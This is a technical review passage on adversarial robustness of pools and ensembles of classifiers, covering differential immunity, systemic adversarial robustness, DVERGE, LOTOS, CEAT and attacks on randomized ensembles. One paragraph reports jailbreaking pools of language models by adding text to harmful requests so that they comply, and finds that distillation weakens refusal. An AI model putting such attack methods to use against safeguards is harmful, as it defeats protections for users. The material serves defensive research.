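Sengupta and colleagues proposed a measure based on the attack that the pool handles worst. An attack's fooling rate on a network is the percentage of test images on which it makes the network give a wrong answer. For each attack u, write high(u) for its fooling rate on the network it affects most and low(u) for its fooling rate on the network it affects least. The differential immunity of the pool is

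D = min_u [ (1 + high(u) − low(u)) / (1 + high(u)) ].

The fraction is large for an attack that works well on one network and badly on another. The pool's score is the lowest fraction over all the attacks. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero. The 1 in the numerator matters when an attack works equally well on every network. It gives stronger attacks of this kind a lower fraction, which would otherwise be zero whether the attack succeeded 5% or 95% of the time.

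Their three MNIST networks were the convolutional network (CNN), the recurrent network (HRNN) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which every unit connects to all units in the previous layer. They made FGSM examples for each, with changes of up to 0.3. The table gives the fooling rates and the resulting fractions.

| Examples made for | CNN | MLP | HRNN | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
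| CNN | 88.4% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 0.29 |
| MLP | 52.5% | 98.0% | 75.9% | 0.47 |
| HRNN | 25.4% | 61.9% | 90.4% | 0.72 |

The differential immunity is 0.29, the lowest of the three. Using three quite different designs gave only weak protection, because examples made for the convolutional network fooled each of the others more than 60% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues tested six ImageNet networks with universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that an attacker can add to any image. They report a differential immunity of 0.34 for this pool, but their published fooling rates give 0.40.

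Differential immunity uses only the most and least affected networks. If each variant's own attack always succeeds against it in the three-variant example, A's attack has fooling rates of 100%, 60% and 80%, which gives a fraction of 41/101, or 0.41. The fraction is 0.50 for B's attack and 0.41 for C's, so the pool scores 0.41. If A's examples fooled C 100% of the time instead of 80%, the average transfer rate would rise to 0.67, but the differential immunity would not change.

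This score can be very misleading in a larger pool. If a pool has nine identical networks and one unrelated network, and no attack transfers between the two groups, then every attack fools some network 100% of the time and another 0%. The pool therefore gets the highest possible score, 1, even though one adversarial example can fool nine of its ten members. The average transfer rate would be 0.8, which would clearly show the problem.

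The score also depends on which attacks the defender includes. Adding an attack can lower it but never raise it, so a high score may mean only that the defender left out the attack that transfers best. Reordered copies score only 1/101 if an attack always works on them, but 1 if no attack in the set works at all, because the formula combines difference with robustness.

Bhardwaj and colleagues adapted the differential immunity formula to forecasting by replacing the fooling rates with forecast errors and dropping both 1s. When they compared noise in one part of the Transformer with noise everywhere, weight distance and differential immunity changed in opposite directions in four of nine combinations of dataset and attack, so a defender's choice between the two methods would often have depended on the measure used. On the electricity data under FGSM, limiting the noise to one part reduced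 the weight distance from 16.0 to 14.8 but raised differential immunity from 0.016 to 0.150. On the appliance data under BIM, it increased the distance by 18% but lowered differential immunity from 0.038 to 0.009.

### Counting the inputs that fool a whole pool

An attacker may be able to use several altered inputs. If each car in a fleet runs a different variant, for example, the threat depends on how few altered road signs would fool most of the fleet. Neither transfer between pairs of variants nor differential immunity measures that number.

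Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, an October preprint, define a measure that does. For one image x and a pool of M models, systemic adversarial robustness at coverage c is

SAR_c(x) = (1/M) · min { |V| : the inputs in V together fool at least cM models }.

V is any set of permitted alterations of x, and |V| is its size. A model counts as fooled if at least one input in V fools it. Low values mean a few inputs fool much of the pool, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call a vulnerability monoculture.

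In the three-variant example, suppose one altered copy of an image fools A and C, another fools B, and no permitted alteration fools all three. Full coverage then takes two inputs, so the value is 2/3. At a coverage of two thirds, the first input is enough, so the value is 1/3. The measure is calculated for each image, and a pool's result is the average over many images. At least four of A's ten examples fool all three variants, so if the ten come from different images, the value at full coverage is 1/3 for at least four of those images. If it is 2/3 for the other six, the average is 0.53.

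Two reordered copies have a value of 1/2, the lowest possible for two models. The pool with nine identical networks has a value of 0.2 at full coverage and 0.1 at 90% coverage, so this measure reveals the duplicates that differential immunity misses. But pools of different sizes are hard to compare, because the lowest possible value for M models is 1/M, which is 0.05 for 20 models and 0.17 for six. If no set of inputs reaches the required coverage, the value is 1 by definition. One model that no input can fool therefore makes the value 1 at full coverage, even if a single input fools all the others. Plotting the value over a range of coverages shows such cases.

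Finding the smallest set exactly is impractical for large pools, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it greedily. They attack all the models together, remove the ones that the resulting input fools, and repeat with the rest until they reach the required coverage. For images, the joint attack is PGD on the average loss of the remaining models. If it fools none of them, they attack one model alone and set it aside if that also fails.

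The estimate can only be too high, because a better attack or a better search might need fewer inputs. A defender who relies on it may therefore think the pool is more diverse than it is. The paper includes a bound on part of this error. Let k* be the true minimum number of inputs, k the greedy result, and m the number of models that the inputs must fool. If the joint attack always fools at least a fraction α of the remaining models that the best possible input would fool, then

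k* ≤ k ≤ (1 + (ln m)/α) · k*.

For a pool of 20 at full coverage, the estimate could be four times too high with a perfect joint attack (α = 1) and seven times too high with α = 0.5. Nobody can observe α for a real attack, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues treat the bound as a guide rather than a guarantee.

The measure was tested on three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers each. In the low-diversity pool, every model had one hidden layer of 256 units and the same training data, and only the random starting weights differed. The medium-diversity pool kept that design but varied the training images, the random transformations applied to them and other training settings. The high-diversity pool varied all of these and the design, with 16 convolutional networks of several types and four plain networks. Average accuracy on clean images was 98.0% in the low-diversity pool, 98.3% in the medium-diversity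 pool and 99.2% in the high-diversity pool.

With changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, the high-diversity pool had much greater systemic robustness than the other two, and it kept its advantage as the limit rose. Some of this advantage may come from the convolutional networks being harder to fool individually, since an image counts as 1 if the attack can't reach the required coverage. None of the pools consisted of variants made from one trained base model, so the experiment does not show how a pool like Morphence's would compare.

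A second experiment tested what happens when all the models learn from one teacher. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 99.5% accuracy on MNIST, used it to label 240,000 more digit images, and trained the 20 high-diversity models further on those labels. They then attacked 1,000 test images. The number of inputs needed to fool 85% of the pool fell substantially, but the success rate of attacks on individual models barely changed.

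This is a reason for concern about systems such as EI-MTD, whose variants all learn from one teacher, although EI-MTD's added loss term may offset the effect. The experiment compared the pool only with its own earlier state, so it can't show whether the teacher's labels made the models more alike or whether training on the same 240,000 images would have done so with any labels.

The same group also tested language models, which an attacker fools by adding text to a harmful request so that the model complies. Fooling every model in a pool of eight took an average of 5.4 inputs before further training, 4.1 after the models were trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after they were also trained on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a pool of six, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. Further training can also make each model easier to attack on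 its own by weakening its tendency to refuse. In a pool of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, but systemic robustness at 85% coverage fell by 15.0% and started falling earlier in training.

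## Training variants so that attacks transfer less

Adding noise to a base model and retraining it produces accurate variants with little computation, but many adversarial examples still work on several of them. Amich and Eshete expected this. Their variants all start from the same weights, and if the noise does only damage that retraining can repair, each variant stays fairly close to the base model.

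Attacks still transfer between networks that start from different random weights. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trained ensembles of three, five and eight such ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. An ensemble is a set of models that answer together, in this case by averaging their predicted probabilities. The networks had little in common except their design and training data. The paper made adversarial images on some of the ensembles and tested them on others. With changes of up to 0.02 per pixel value, an ensemble of three got only 0.1% of the images right. The scoring was strict, since an image counted as correct only if the ensemble correctly classified all 30 altered copies of it.

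Yang and colleagues, following a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues, attribute the transfer of attacks to the features that networks learn. Robust features, such as the shape of a cat's ears, survive small changes to the pixels. Non-robust features are faint patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to a person. A small change can erase them or replace them with the pattern of another class. Networks trained separately on the same images tend to learn similar non-robust features, so the same alteration misleads them.

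The variants also need to be accurate, which makes transfer harder to reduce. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) cites earlier work showing that as two models become more accurate, their class boundaries become more alike and more adversarial examples transfer between them.

### What lowered transfer in Morphence

Amich and Eshete used pools of four variants to measure how each step of their method affects the average transfer rate. To test the transformed training data, they left out adversarial training and compared pools where they retrained every variant on the original images with pools where they retrained each variant on its own shifted or rotated version of those images.

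| Dataset | Attack | Same images for all variants | Different version for each variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | SPSA | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | SPSA | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Attacks transferred less in all four cases, but on CIFAR-10 an FGSM example that fooled one variant still fooled another 86% of the time. Part of that figure comes from images that the variants misclassify even without an attack. The FGSM attacker also crafted its examples on the base model, so they tend to exploit what the variants inherited from it.

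In pools where three of the four variants had adversarial training, adding more noise to the weights also generally lowered transfer, though not steadily. On CIFAR-10, transfer peaked at a noise scale of 0.03, where the pool was also least accurate under FGSM and SPSA, and accuracy improved as transfer fell. On MNIST, lower transfer did not make the pool more robust, since more noise reduced its accuracy on altered digits too.

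Attacks transferred most when none of the four variants was adversarially trained, least when two (on MNIST) or three (on CIFAR-10) were, and more again when all four were. Amich and Eshete attribute this increase to four adversarially trained variants being more alike than a mixed group.

The number of mixed pairs, which combine an adversarially trained variant with a clean-trained one, makes this plausible. Four variants form six pairs, and if p of the variants are adversarially trained, p(4 − p) of the pairs are mixed. There are no mixed pairs at p = 0 or p = 4, three at p = 1 or p = 3, and four at p = 2. If mixed pairs share the fewest adversarial examples, transfer should be lowest near p = 2. The minimum can move to p = 3 if two adversarially trained variants share fewer adversarial examples than two clean-trained ones, which is consistent with transfer being lower at p = 4 than at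 p = 0.

However, the pool with the least transfer was not the most robust. Accuracy under FGSM and SPSA kept rising up to p = 4 on both datasets, even though transfer had risen again by that point. Each variant had become harder to fool, which outweighed the loss of variety among them.

### Varied wrong answers and misaligned gradients

Morphence makes its variants differ by chance and measures transfer afterward. Researchers who work on ensembles have instead put the difference into the training loss:

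total loss = classification loss + α · (similarity between the models).

The weight α sets how much accuracy the training may give up for variety. The methods differ mainly in what they count as similarity.

Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains models to differ in their non-maximal predictions, the probabilities that a model gives to every class except its top one. Suppose three models all give a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat. ADP's loss term favors models that spread the remaining 10% differently, so that one gives more of it to "dog", another to "frog" and the third to "truck". The models still agree on the right answer, but if an attacker pushes the image toward "dog", only one of them should already favor that class as its second choice. ADP's weakness is that its loss term measures the models' outputs on training images and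 does not directly control how those outputs change when someone alters an image.

Kariyappa and Qureshi proposed gradient alignment loss (GAL) in the same year. It includes a term based on the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of each pair of models, so training makes the gradients point in more different directions. A small step that attacks one model should then have little effect on the others.

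Neither ADP nor GAL worked well when Yang and colleagues tested them on ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. They attacked each network with PGD, allowing changes of up to 0.03, on 1,000 images that all three had classified correctly. In the ADP ensemble, 60% to 70% of the attacks on one network also fooled another. In the GAL ensemble, more than 80% transferred between two of the three networks.

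Misaligned gradients can also make an ensemble look more robust than it is. An attacker who wants to fool several models at once usually follows the average of their gradients. If the gradients oppose one another, they partly cancel, and PGD can stall even when an allowed perturbation would fool one of the models. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) warn that GAL and similar methods can inflate measured robustness this way when a system picks one model at random for each query.

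With eight networks and input changes of up to 0.02, ADP kept 4.9% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 0.4% on adversarial examples made against other ensembles. A white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well, so Yang and colleagues suspected that ADP's gradients were misleading the attack.

### Training each model on the others' weaknesses

DVERGE (diversifying vulnerabilities for enhanced robust generation of ensembles) works with adversarial examples directly. Take two training images, such as a ship x and a frog x_s, and a model f_j from the ensemble. The method looks for an altered frog that looks like a ship to f_j at one of its layers, l. It chooses the image z that minimizes

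‖f_jˡ(z) − f_jˡ(x)‖², with ‖z − x_s‖ ≤ ε in the maximum norm.

Here f_jˡ is the list of values that the model computes at layer l. The result still looks like a frog to a person, but it carries the non-robust features that f_j associates with ships. Every other model then trains on this image with the label "frog". Writing x'_j for the altered image made for model j, and y_s for the label of x_s, model i minimizes

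Σ_{j≠i} L(f_i(x'_j), y_s).

To keep this loss low, model i must not rely on the same patterns as the other models. Each batch of images is used to update every model in turn, and the layer is chosen at random each epoch. Yang and colleagues first considered maximizing a measure of the difference between models, but that measure has no upper limit, so training could have diverged. They also dropped the ordinary loss on clean images, because an altered image of a frog is close enough to the original to teach the model what frogs look like.

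DVERGE's procedure resembles adversarial training but restricts each model less. In adversarial training, a model learns from attacks on itself and has to give up its non-robust features, many of which help it classify ordinary images. DVERGE lets each model keep such features as long as the other models use different ones. In the test that ADP and GAL failed, only 3% to 6% of attacks transferred between DVERGE's three networks.

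The next table gives results for ensembles of three models with changes of up to 0.03. The transfer attacks came from ordinary ensembles, and the white-box attacks used the tested ensemble itself.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attacks | Accuracy under white-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 0% |
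| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4% | 75.3% | 44.1% |

DVERGE kept most of the clean accuracy and resisted about half of the transfer attacks, but it gave almost no protection against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the whole ensemble. The attacker can then search for one adversarial example that exploits all the models' different weaknesses. Increasing the ensemble to eight networks raised accuracy to 65.0% under transfer attacks and 10.7% under white-box attacks.

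The ensemble's accuracy also depended heavily on ε, the size of the changes allowed during training. With ε = 0.03, the transfer rate within the trio was already only 8% to 10%, but the ensemble classified only 4.2% of images correctly under transfer attacks from outside. Raising ε to 0.07 cut the internal transfer rate to between 3% and 6% and raised that accuracy to 53.2%. A low transfer rate inside a pool is therefore a poor predictor of the pool's accuracy on adversarial examples made elsewhere.

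Larger ensembles could also contain pairs of networks between which attacks often transferred. In one ensemble of five networks trained with ε = 0.07, 79% of the attacks on the second network also fooled the fourth, and 48% transferred the other way. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain this and used a smaller ε for ensembles of five and eight networks.

### The conflict between smoothness and diversity

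GAL controls the gradients only at the original image. TRS, a 2021 method whose name stands for transferability reduced smooth training, adds a second requirement. It keeps the gradients of different models misaligned and also limits how quickly each gradient changes as the input changes. A standard bound from calculus shows why both matter. If β is the fastest rate at which model B's gradient can change, then for any alteration δ,

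L_B(x + δ) ≤ L_B(x) + ∇L_B(x) · δ + (β/2)‖δ‖².

If δ points along model A's gradient and that gradient is perpendicular to model B's, the middle term is zero. B's loss can then rise only through the last term, which is small if β is small. GAL acts only on the middle term, while TRS acts on both.

This is one meaning of "smooth". The word can also refer to how quickly a model's output changes, which the Lipschitz constant measures. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

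‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ L‖x − x'‖

for all inputs x and x', and L is the smallest number for which this holds. The two meanings are quite different. A steep straight line has a large Lipschitz constant, yet its gradient never changes, so β is zero.

A small Lipschitz constant should make a single network more robust, because a small change to the input can then change the output only a little. To control the constant, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. In a plain chain of 18 layers, a limit of 2 per layer allows a total stretch of up to 2¹⁸, or 262,144, while a limit of 1 allows no stretching.

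They found that lower limits made individual ResNet-18 networks more robust but also made attacks transfer between them more often. They counted transfer only on images that both networks classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary mistakes can't account for the increase. They suggest that tight limits leave training with fewer possible solutions, so separately trained networks end up more alike.

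Their theoretical argument is weaker. They show that if both models' losses have Lipschitz constant L and the attack moves each image by at most ε, the gap between the models' average losses can grow by at most 2Lε. A small L therefore forces the models to react similarly, but it also prevents the attack from raising either loss by more than Lε, so the bound is also consistent with an attack that fails on both. The evidence for the conflict comes from the experiments, and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues call the idea a conjecture.

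Their remedy, LOTOS (layer-wise orthogonalization for training robust ensembles), keeps the limits and adds a term that makes matching layers respond to different directions. Let A and B be the matrices for the same layer in two networks, and let v_A and v_B be the unit-length inputs that each matrix stretches most. The penalty for that layer is

max(0, ‖A v_B‖ − m) + max(0, ‖B v_A‖ − m),

where m is the largest response that the method tolerates. An attacker gets the most effect on the first network by changing the layer's input along v_A, and the penalty makes the second network respond weakly to that change. For example, suppose A multiplies the horizontal part of an input by 1 and the vertical part by 0.2, while B does the opposite. Each matrix shrinks the other's favorite direction to a length of 0.2, so with m = 0.8, the value used in most of the experiments, the penalty is zero. If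 B were identical to A, each response would have length 1 and the penalty would be 0.4.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks made on separately trained networks.

| Networks | One | Three | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Limited to a spectral norm of 1 per layer | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Limited, with LOTOS | | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Limiting the layers improved a single network by about ten percentage points, but adding eight more such networks added only 1.3 more. Adding more ordinary networks helped just as little, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the limits made ensembles worse. It does show that adding networks helps very little unless something makes them differ. With LOTOS, going from three networks to nine added almost 13 points.

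The benefit depends heavily on the network's design. Batch normalization, a common layer that rescales intermediate values during training, makes the spectral norm harder to control. In ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks that kept these layers, accuracy was 30.3% with ordinary training, 35.2% with the limits and 36.3% with LOTOS. LOTOS also added little to adversarial training. Adversarially trained ensembles scored 60.1% with neither method, 60.9% with the limits and 61.7% with LOTOS, differences about as large as the variation between runs.

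Combining LOTOS with TRS worked better. On CIFAR-10, TRS alone had 30.8% accuracy under attack, close to that of an ordinary ensemble. Adding LOTOS raised this to 41.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.4% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised accuracy under attack from 12.3% to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy by six points.

LOTOS itself adds little training time. For three ResNet-18 networks, an epoch took 33 seconds with ordinary training, 75 with the limits and 79 with LOTOS. Applying the penalty to the first layer alone worked almost as well as applying it to every layer, so the method can also be used with networks of different designs.

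The increase in transfer can be useful. In the dissertation *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025), it helps a method for making a trained model forget some of its data, because the method works better when adversarial examples transfer from the original model to one retrained without that data.

### Adversarial training that depends on the other models

In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which trains every model on images made by attacking the ensemble's joint decision. They reason that in an ensemble of three models, a, b and c, a's answer matters most on images where b and c disagree. These images lie near the ensemble's decision boundary, so model a gets extra training on them.

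Write h_b and h_c for the probabilities that b and c give to the true class, and x' for the altered image. Model a's loss is the usual adversarial training loss plus two terms:

s · exp(s · |h_b(x) − h_c(x)|) · |f_a(x) − y|²

t · exp(t · |h_b(x') − h_c(x')|) · |f_a(x') − f_a(x)|².

The term with s trains model a to classify the clean image correctly, and the term with t trains it to give the altered image the same prediction as the clean one. The exponential raises the weight where b and c disagree. If t = 5 and the two models assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the true class, the factor is e⁴, or about 55, whereas if they agree, the factor is 1. An earlier version switched a term on or off depending on whether b and c agreed, but the sudden jumps slowed training.

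Li and colleagues tested their ensemble on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, allowing changes of up to 0.031. With s = 1 and t = 5, the ensemble had a clean accuracy of 85.7% and a robust accuracy of 51.8%. With s = 5 and t = 1, it had 89.1% and 46.7%. In their tests, DVERGE reached 85.4% and 44.3%, and TRS reached 80.4% and 39.1%.

The comparison is not entirely even, because its versions of ADP, GAL and TRS used a different training schedule and a single optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) for all the models together. But adding the two CEAT terms to those methods also raised their robust accuracy, by about 7 points for ADP and TRS and by more than 9 for GAL.

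CEAT also had the lowest success rates for attacks transferred between models. This does not necessarily mean that its models are more varied, because attacks on a single CEAT model also succeeded less often than attacks on a single model from any of the other ensembles, and a model that is hard to fool will also resist attacks made against other models. The loss also does not reward differences between the models.

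### Starting from copies of one base model

A defender who already has a base model could add one of these loss terms while retraining the variants, but the variants can't start as exact copies. The methods treat all the models alike, so identical copies trained on the same images receive identical updates and stay identical. The defender would first have to make the copies differ, for instance by adding noise to their weights, as Morphence does.

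DVERGE is the best candidate after that step. Yang and colleagues write that training can start from any models already trained on clean data. Their own experiments started from trained ordinary ensembles, which worked slightly better than starting from random weights. The networks in those ensembles had been trained separately, however, so the experiments don't show whether DVERGE can separate noisy copies of one network. The full training took 10.5 hours for three small networks on one graphics card, compared with one hour for an ordinary ensemble and 11.5 for adversarial training. Transfer fell early in training, so a shorter run might be enough.

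The other methods were designed for models that train together from the start. GAL needs a modified activation function, which is the function applied to each layer's weighted sums, so a typical base model would have to be changed before a defender could use GAL with it. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained their LOTOS ensembles from random weights. The LOTOS penalty depends only on the layers' weights, so a defender could also compute it for noisy copies, but would have to bring the base model's layers within the limits without ruining its accuracy. CEAT could in principle continue from trained variants, though Li and colleagues did not test this.

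These loss terms compare models only with others in the same ensemble, so a replacement pool trained by the same method can share many weaknesses with the old one, even when the models within each pool share few. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who trains separate DVERGE ensembles and makes adversarial images on those. At changes of up to 0.03, the accuracy of a three-network ensemble dropped from 51.0% to 23.8%, and that of an eight-network ensemble from 65.0% to 32.0%. A defender could try to prevent this by including the retired variants' adversarial examples when training the next pool, but each replacement would then require more computation.

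## How much diversity is enough

DVERGE cut the share of attacks that transferred between its networks to a few percent, yet an attacker with access to all the networks still fooled the ensemble almost every time. To see how this can happen, it helps to set out the usual argument for a pool in steps:

1. An attacker can fool each variant on its own.
2. An adversarial example made for one variant seldom fools another.
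3. The attacker can't foresee which variant will answer.
4. So most attacks fail.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the attacker can look for a *joint adversarial example*, a single altered input that fools several variants at once. If it fools all of them, it doesn't matter which one answers.

### Why low transfer doesn't rule out a joint adversarial example

Suppose one classifier uses only the top half of each image and another uses only the bottom half. To fool the top classifier, an attacker changes only pixels in the top half, each by up to ε, so the bottom classifier's answer stays the same. Attacks on the bottom classifier likewise don't affect the top one, so the average transfer rate is zero. But the attacker can make both changes to one image. No pixel has then changed by more than the allowed ε, and the image fools both classifiers.

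Variants protect one another only if the alterations that fool them conflict. Suppose two classifiers correctly label a photograph at its average brightness of 0.50. One makes a mistake if the brightness rises above 0.60, and the other if it falls below 0.40. An attacker who can change the brightness by 0.12 can fool either classifier, but not both with the same photograph, because its average brightness can't be above 0.60 and below 0.40 at once. The average transfer rate for this pair is zero, but it can also be zero for a pair whose alterations can be combined to fool both classifiers. The usual transfer test can therefore give the same result for a pair that offers real protection and a pair that offers none.

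*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) includes a test of this kind. A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform a task about equally well in different ways. The test used ten image classifiers that shared one frozen feature extractor and differed in the layers on top of it. Adversarial examples made for one classifier greatly reduced its accuracy but transferred poorly to the other nine. This supports step 2 even for closely related models. But each attack targeted a single classifier, so the test doesn't show whether one input could fool all ten.

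Choosing a variant at random doesn't make a pool secure, because an attacker who can't predict the choice can look for an input that works whatever the choice is. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how this defeated a defense by Xie and colleagues, which enlarged each image by a small random amount and placed it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, giving about 12,500 possible combinations. In Xie and colleagues' own tests, the strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally classified correctly. They dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". The later, successful attack used *expectation over transformation* (EOT), which adjusts an image according to its average effect over the random choices. A pool with thousands of possible variants can likewise have weaknesses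 that nearly all of them share.

### Two models with equal odds

One example is a system that picks one of two models at random, with equal odds, for each query. The attacker knows both models and the odds but not which model will answer, and has one attempt per image. (A later section covers repeated attempts.) For a given limit on how much the attacker can alter an image, every test image belongs to one of five groups.

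| Group | What the attacker can do | Best chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| a | Fool both models with one input | 100% |
| b | Fool either model, but only with different inputs | 50% |
| c1 | Fool only model 1 | 50% |
| c2 | Fool only model 2 | 50% |
| d | Fool neither model | 0% |

If the letters also stand for the percentage of images in each group, the system's expected error under attack is

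a + b/2 + (c1 + c2)/2.

Model 1 alone would fail on a + b + c1 of the images, and model 2 alone on a + b + c2. The better of the two therefore has an error of a + b + min(c1, c2). Subtracting the error of the mix leaves

b/2 − |c1 − c2|/2,

so mixing beats the better model only if b > |c1 − c2|. Group b provides the whole benefit. The difference between c1 and c2 is the cost of sometimes letting the weaker model answer.

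Suppose a = 30, b = 30, c1 = c2 = 10 and d = 20. Each model alone fails on 70% of the images, so its robust accuracy is 30%. The mix fails on 30 + 15 + 10 = 55%, so its robust accuracy is 45%. Now suppose the attacker finds a joint adversarial example for every image in group b. Those images move to group a, the error rises to 60 + 10 = 70%, and the gain disappears, even though each model alone is as robust as before.

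Mixing can also weaken the defense. With a = 30, b = 10, c1 = 5, c2 = 25 and d = 30, model 1 fails on 45% of the images, model 2 on 65% and the mix on 50%, so the defender should use model 1 for every query.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this condition and also worked out the best odds. If model 1 answers with probability q, the error is

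a + b · max(q, 1 − q) + c1 · q + c2 · (1 − q),

because for images in group b the attacker targets whichever model is more likely to answer. From q = 1/2 to q = 1, the error changes in a straight line with slope b + c1 − c2, so its lowest value must be at one end. The same holds from 0 to 1/2. The best choice is therefore either equal odds or a single model for every query, and odds such as 90 to 10 can at most tie with one of these. One might have expected the stronger model to deserve a somewhat larger share of the queries, but it never does.

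### Diverse networks under a stronger attack

In 2022, Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a system that picks at random among three ResNet-20 networks trained with DVERGE to have different weaknesses. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others but none of those made for itself. Judging by these figures alone, an attack on one network would leave the system right about 58% of the time, the average of 0%, 87% and 87%.

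With changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value, the system scored 43.36% under a standard attack, close to the 45.66% of a single adversarially trained ResNet-20. Under an attack designed for randomized ensembles, it scored 14.88%, so the average altered image fooled about 2.55 of the three networks. If no image fooled more than one network, the score would have been at least 67%.

The standard attack, adaptive PGD, follows the gradient of the average loss, much as EOT does. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that when the models are linear and there are two classes, this amounts to attacking a blend of the models, which may not behave like any of them. For example, suppose moving an image one unit to the right fools model 1, moving it one unit up fools model 2, and the attacker may move it 1.2 units in total. The average gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal move of 1.2 units takes the image only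 0.85 to the right and 0.85 up, which fools neither model. The pool therefore appears perfectly robust, even though moving the image 1.2 units to the right would have fooled model 1 and succeeded half the time.

If the limit rises to 1.5, the diagonal move covers 1.06 units in each direction and fools both models. The image is now in group a instead of group b, although the models and the right angle between their gradients have not changed. Whether a pool is diverse enough therefore depends on how much the attacker may change the image.

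The stronger attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), works through the models one at a time. It starts with the model most likely to be picked to answer, treats it as linear near the current image, and moves the image toward the nearest class boundary. For each further model, it calculates the push needed to cross that model's boundary too, and keeps the change only if the system's expected accuracy doesn't rise. It repeats this process in small steps.

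For linear models with two classes, ARC is guaranteed to find an adversarial example if one exists and every model classified the original input correctly. It may not find the most damaging example, and the guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. The true robust accuracy of the DVERGE system could therefore be lower than 14.88%.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also used ARC to attack boosted adversarial training (BAT), which Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues proposed in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). BAT adversarially trains one network, then trains another on images that fool the first. In the main experiments, the added network was used for 20% of queries. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive PGD, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone.

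When Dbouk and Shanbhag rebuilt BAT with ResNet-20 networks, its accuracy was 61.10% under adaptive PGD but only 40.71% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone scored 45.66%. BAT also did worse than its adversarially trained network in the other four designs they tried. Giving adaptive PGD ten random restarts, which usually strengthens an attack, raised BAT's measured accuracy slightly, to 62.95%. The restarts found images with a higher average loss, but those images didn't fool the networks more often.

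A short calculation shows that the original 55% could not have been right. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool BAT's added network on every image. In the experiments of Pinot and colleagues, they could also fool the adversarially trained network on at least 58% of images. Suppose they attack the adversarially trained network on those images and the added network on the rest. The system then gives the right answer at most 20% of the time on the 58% and 80% of the time on the remaining 42%, or

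0.58 × 0.2 + 0.42 × 0.8 = 45.2%

overall. This limit holds however different the two networks are, because it already assumes that no input fools both.

### More than two models

With a larger pool, the attacker's best input for an image is the one that fools the largest share of the variants, with each variant weighted by its probability of answering. The pool's expected error under attack is the average of that share over all images. Results for pairs of variants aren't enough to calculate this error. Suppose an attacker can fool any two of three equally likely variants with one input. If some input fools all three, the attack always succeeds, but otherwise it succeeds two thirds of the time. Even a joint attack on every pair would give the same results in both cases.

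Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, define the *matching penny gap* of an image as the share of the pool that an attacker can fool using separate inputs, minus the largest share they can fool with one. The name comes from a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. They proved that

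error of the mix = average error of its members − average gap.

In the two-model example with 45% robust accuracy, the members' average error is 70%. The gap is 50% for images in group b and zero for all others, so its average is 15%. The error of the mix is therefore 70% − 15% = 55%, as before. A mix beats its best member exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' average error and the best member's error.

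If two-class models have parallel boundaries, the gap is always zero, because an input that crosses the farthest boundary within reach has also crossed all the nearer ones. The classifiers that told day from night at slightly different brightness levels are an example. A pool of such classifiers would be no more robust than its best member, however many it contained.

In the opposite extreme case, an image lies at the center of a circle whose radius is the attacker's limit, and each classifier has a straight boundary that touches the circle at a different point. The attacker can fool any one classifier by moving the image to that point, but no point within the circle fools two. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that a classifier drawn at random from infinitely many of these has zero error under attack.

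This protection is fragile in a finite pool. With ten boundaries spaced evenly around the circle, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. If they can move the image just over 5% farther, they can reach a point where two boundaries cross, which raises their success rate to 20%. Doubling the original distance limit raises it to 40%.

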